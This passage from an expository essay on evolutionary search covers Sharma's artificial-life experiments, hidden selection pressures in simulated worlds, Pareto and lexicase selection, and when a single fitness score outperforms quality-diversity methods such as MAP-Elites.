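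A run counted as active if enough changes to the genome lasted more than 500 generations. This is a fairly weak test of adaptation, because changes with no effect could also last that long. In a population of 512, drift typically needs about 1,000 generations to remove the initial variety.

In all seven surviving runs, a measure of the complexity of the agents' behaviour levelled off between 140 and 155. Sharma suspected that complexity would grow if agents could alter their surroundings, so the next version let them release a lasting chemical.

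In ten runs of that experiment, agents spent energy to release the chemical into the environment. In ten sham runs, which served as a control, they spent the same energy but the program never added the chemical. Any difference between the two groups would have to come from the chemical itself, not from the energy spent releasing it. The groups did not differ, as complexity didn't grow in either over 50,000 generations and the agents' sequences of actions were equally simple.

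A later version used a different genome and protected new designs from established competitors. Its agents' neural networks grew from about 52 nodes to 467 over 5,000 generations. Sharma argues that the growth was useful, partly because a run limited to 52 nodes stagnated. But the validation tests used a single random seed. Performance also stayed stable until more than 80% of the large network's connections were gone, which suggests that many of them weren't needed. In a companion paper, *Genesis*, Sharma (2026) says that no experiment has yet met the project's stricter standard for open-ended growth.

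Removing the fitness function doesn't remove selection, because the rules of the simulated world still affect which agents survive and reproduce. Suppose two types of agent have equally many children, but 90% of one type's children survive and only 80% of the other's do. If the two types start out equally common, the first is about 360 times as common as the second after 50 generations.

The preference is even more explicit in Genesis. According to the companion paper, the program chooses survivors by Pareto dominance on three objectives, which are not added together: energy efficiency, resource acquisition and the stability of interactions. The running cost also favours short genomes, because it is proportional to genome length to the power of 1.5, so doubling the length multiplies the cost by about 2.8. Sharma suggests that fixed physics may cause the complexity ceiling, and this cost could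 be part of the reason.

This method has no explicit score that could rank agents wrongly, but the world's rules can still favour the wrong agents. It doesn't protect variety by itself, so Genesis needs a mechanism to restore it. Luck still affects which agents survive, even without noisy test scores to inflate. If honest agents took over such a world, a researcher would have to ask whether honesty was useful in general or only under that world's rules for food, energy and reproduction.

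### When one score is better

If the target can be measured directly and easily, these methods may be unnecessary. In the team example, a researcher who could measure reliable help for every agent should select for it. From an equal split of effort, every step towards the ideal agent raises the score, so the search does not need to preserve pure helpers and pure checkers. A grid with 100 cells would spread 1,000 evaluations across all of them, an average of ten each, although the researcher wanted only one kind of agent.

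A single score is also easier to check. The researcher can retest the winner on new tasks and report one result with a margin of error. With a Pareto front or a grid, someone still has to choose what to report, and that choice can be harder for readers to see than a fitness function stated in the methods section.

More variety doesn't reliably produce better agents. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) studied evolution guided by language models and found that how often a model improved on the best score so far predicted how well its search did, but the novelty of its proposals did not.

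Even a deceptive problem may not require a reward for diversity. In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) kept the usual reward for approaching the goal in a maze but recorded it separately for each region. To choose each parent, their program put the regions in a random order, kept only the agents that did best in the first, then the best of those in the second, and so on. This method, lexicase selection, lets agents with different strengths become parents. It found the best solution faster than MAP-Elites, although MAP-Elites generally explored more widely when the maze task wasn't deceptive.

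A search can still be hard when success can be measured directly. Lehman and Stanley could tell exactly whether a robot had reached the goal, but that measure couldn't guide the search until one did, and rewarding robots for getting closer to the goal led the search the wrong way. In *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026), a search that preserved different behaviours reached a higher maximum score than one that optimised only the score, because it escaped dead ends. In such cases, a researcher can use novelty or a grid to choose parents and still use the direct measure to choose the winner.
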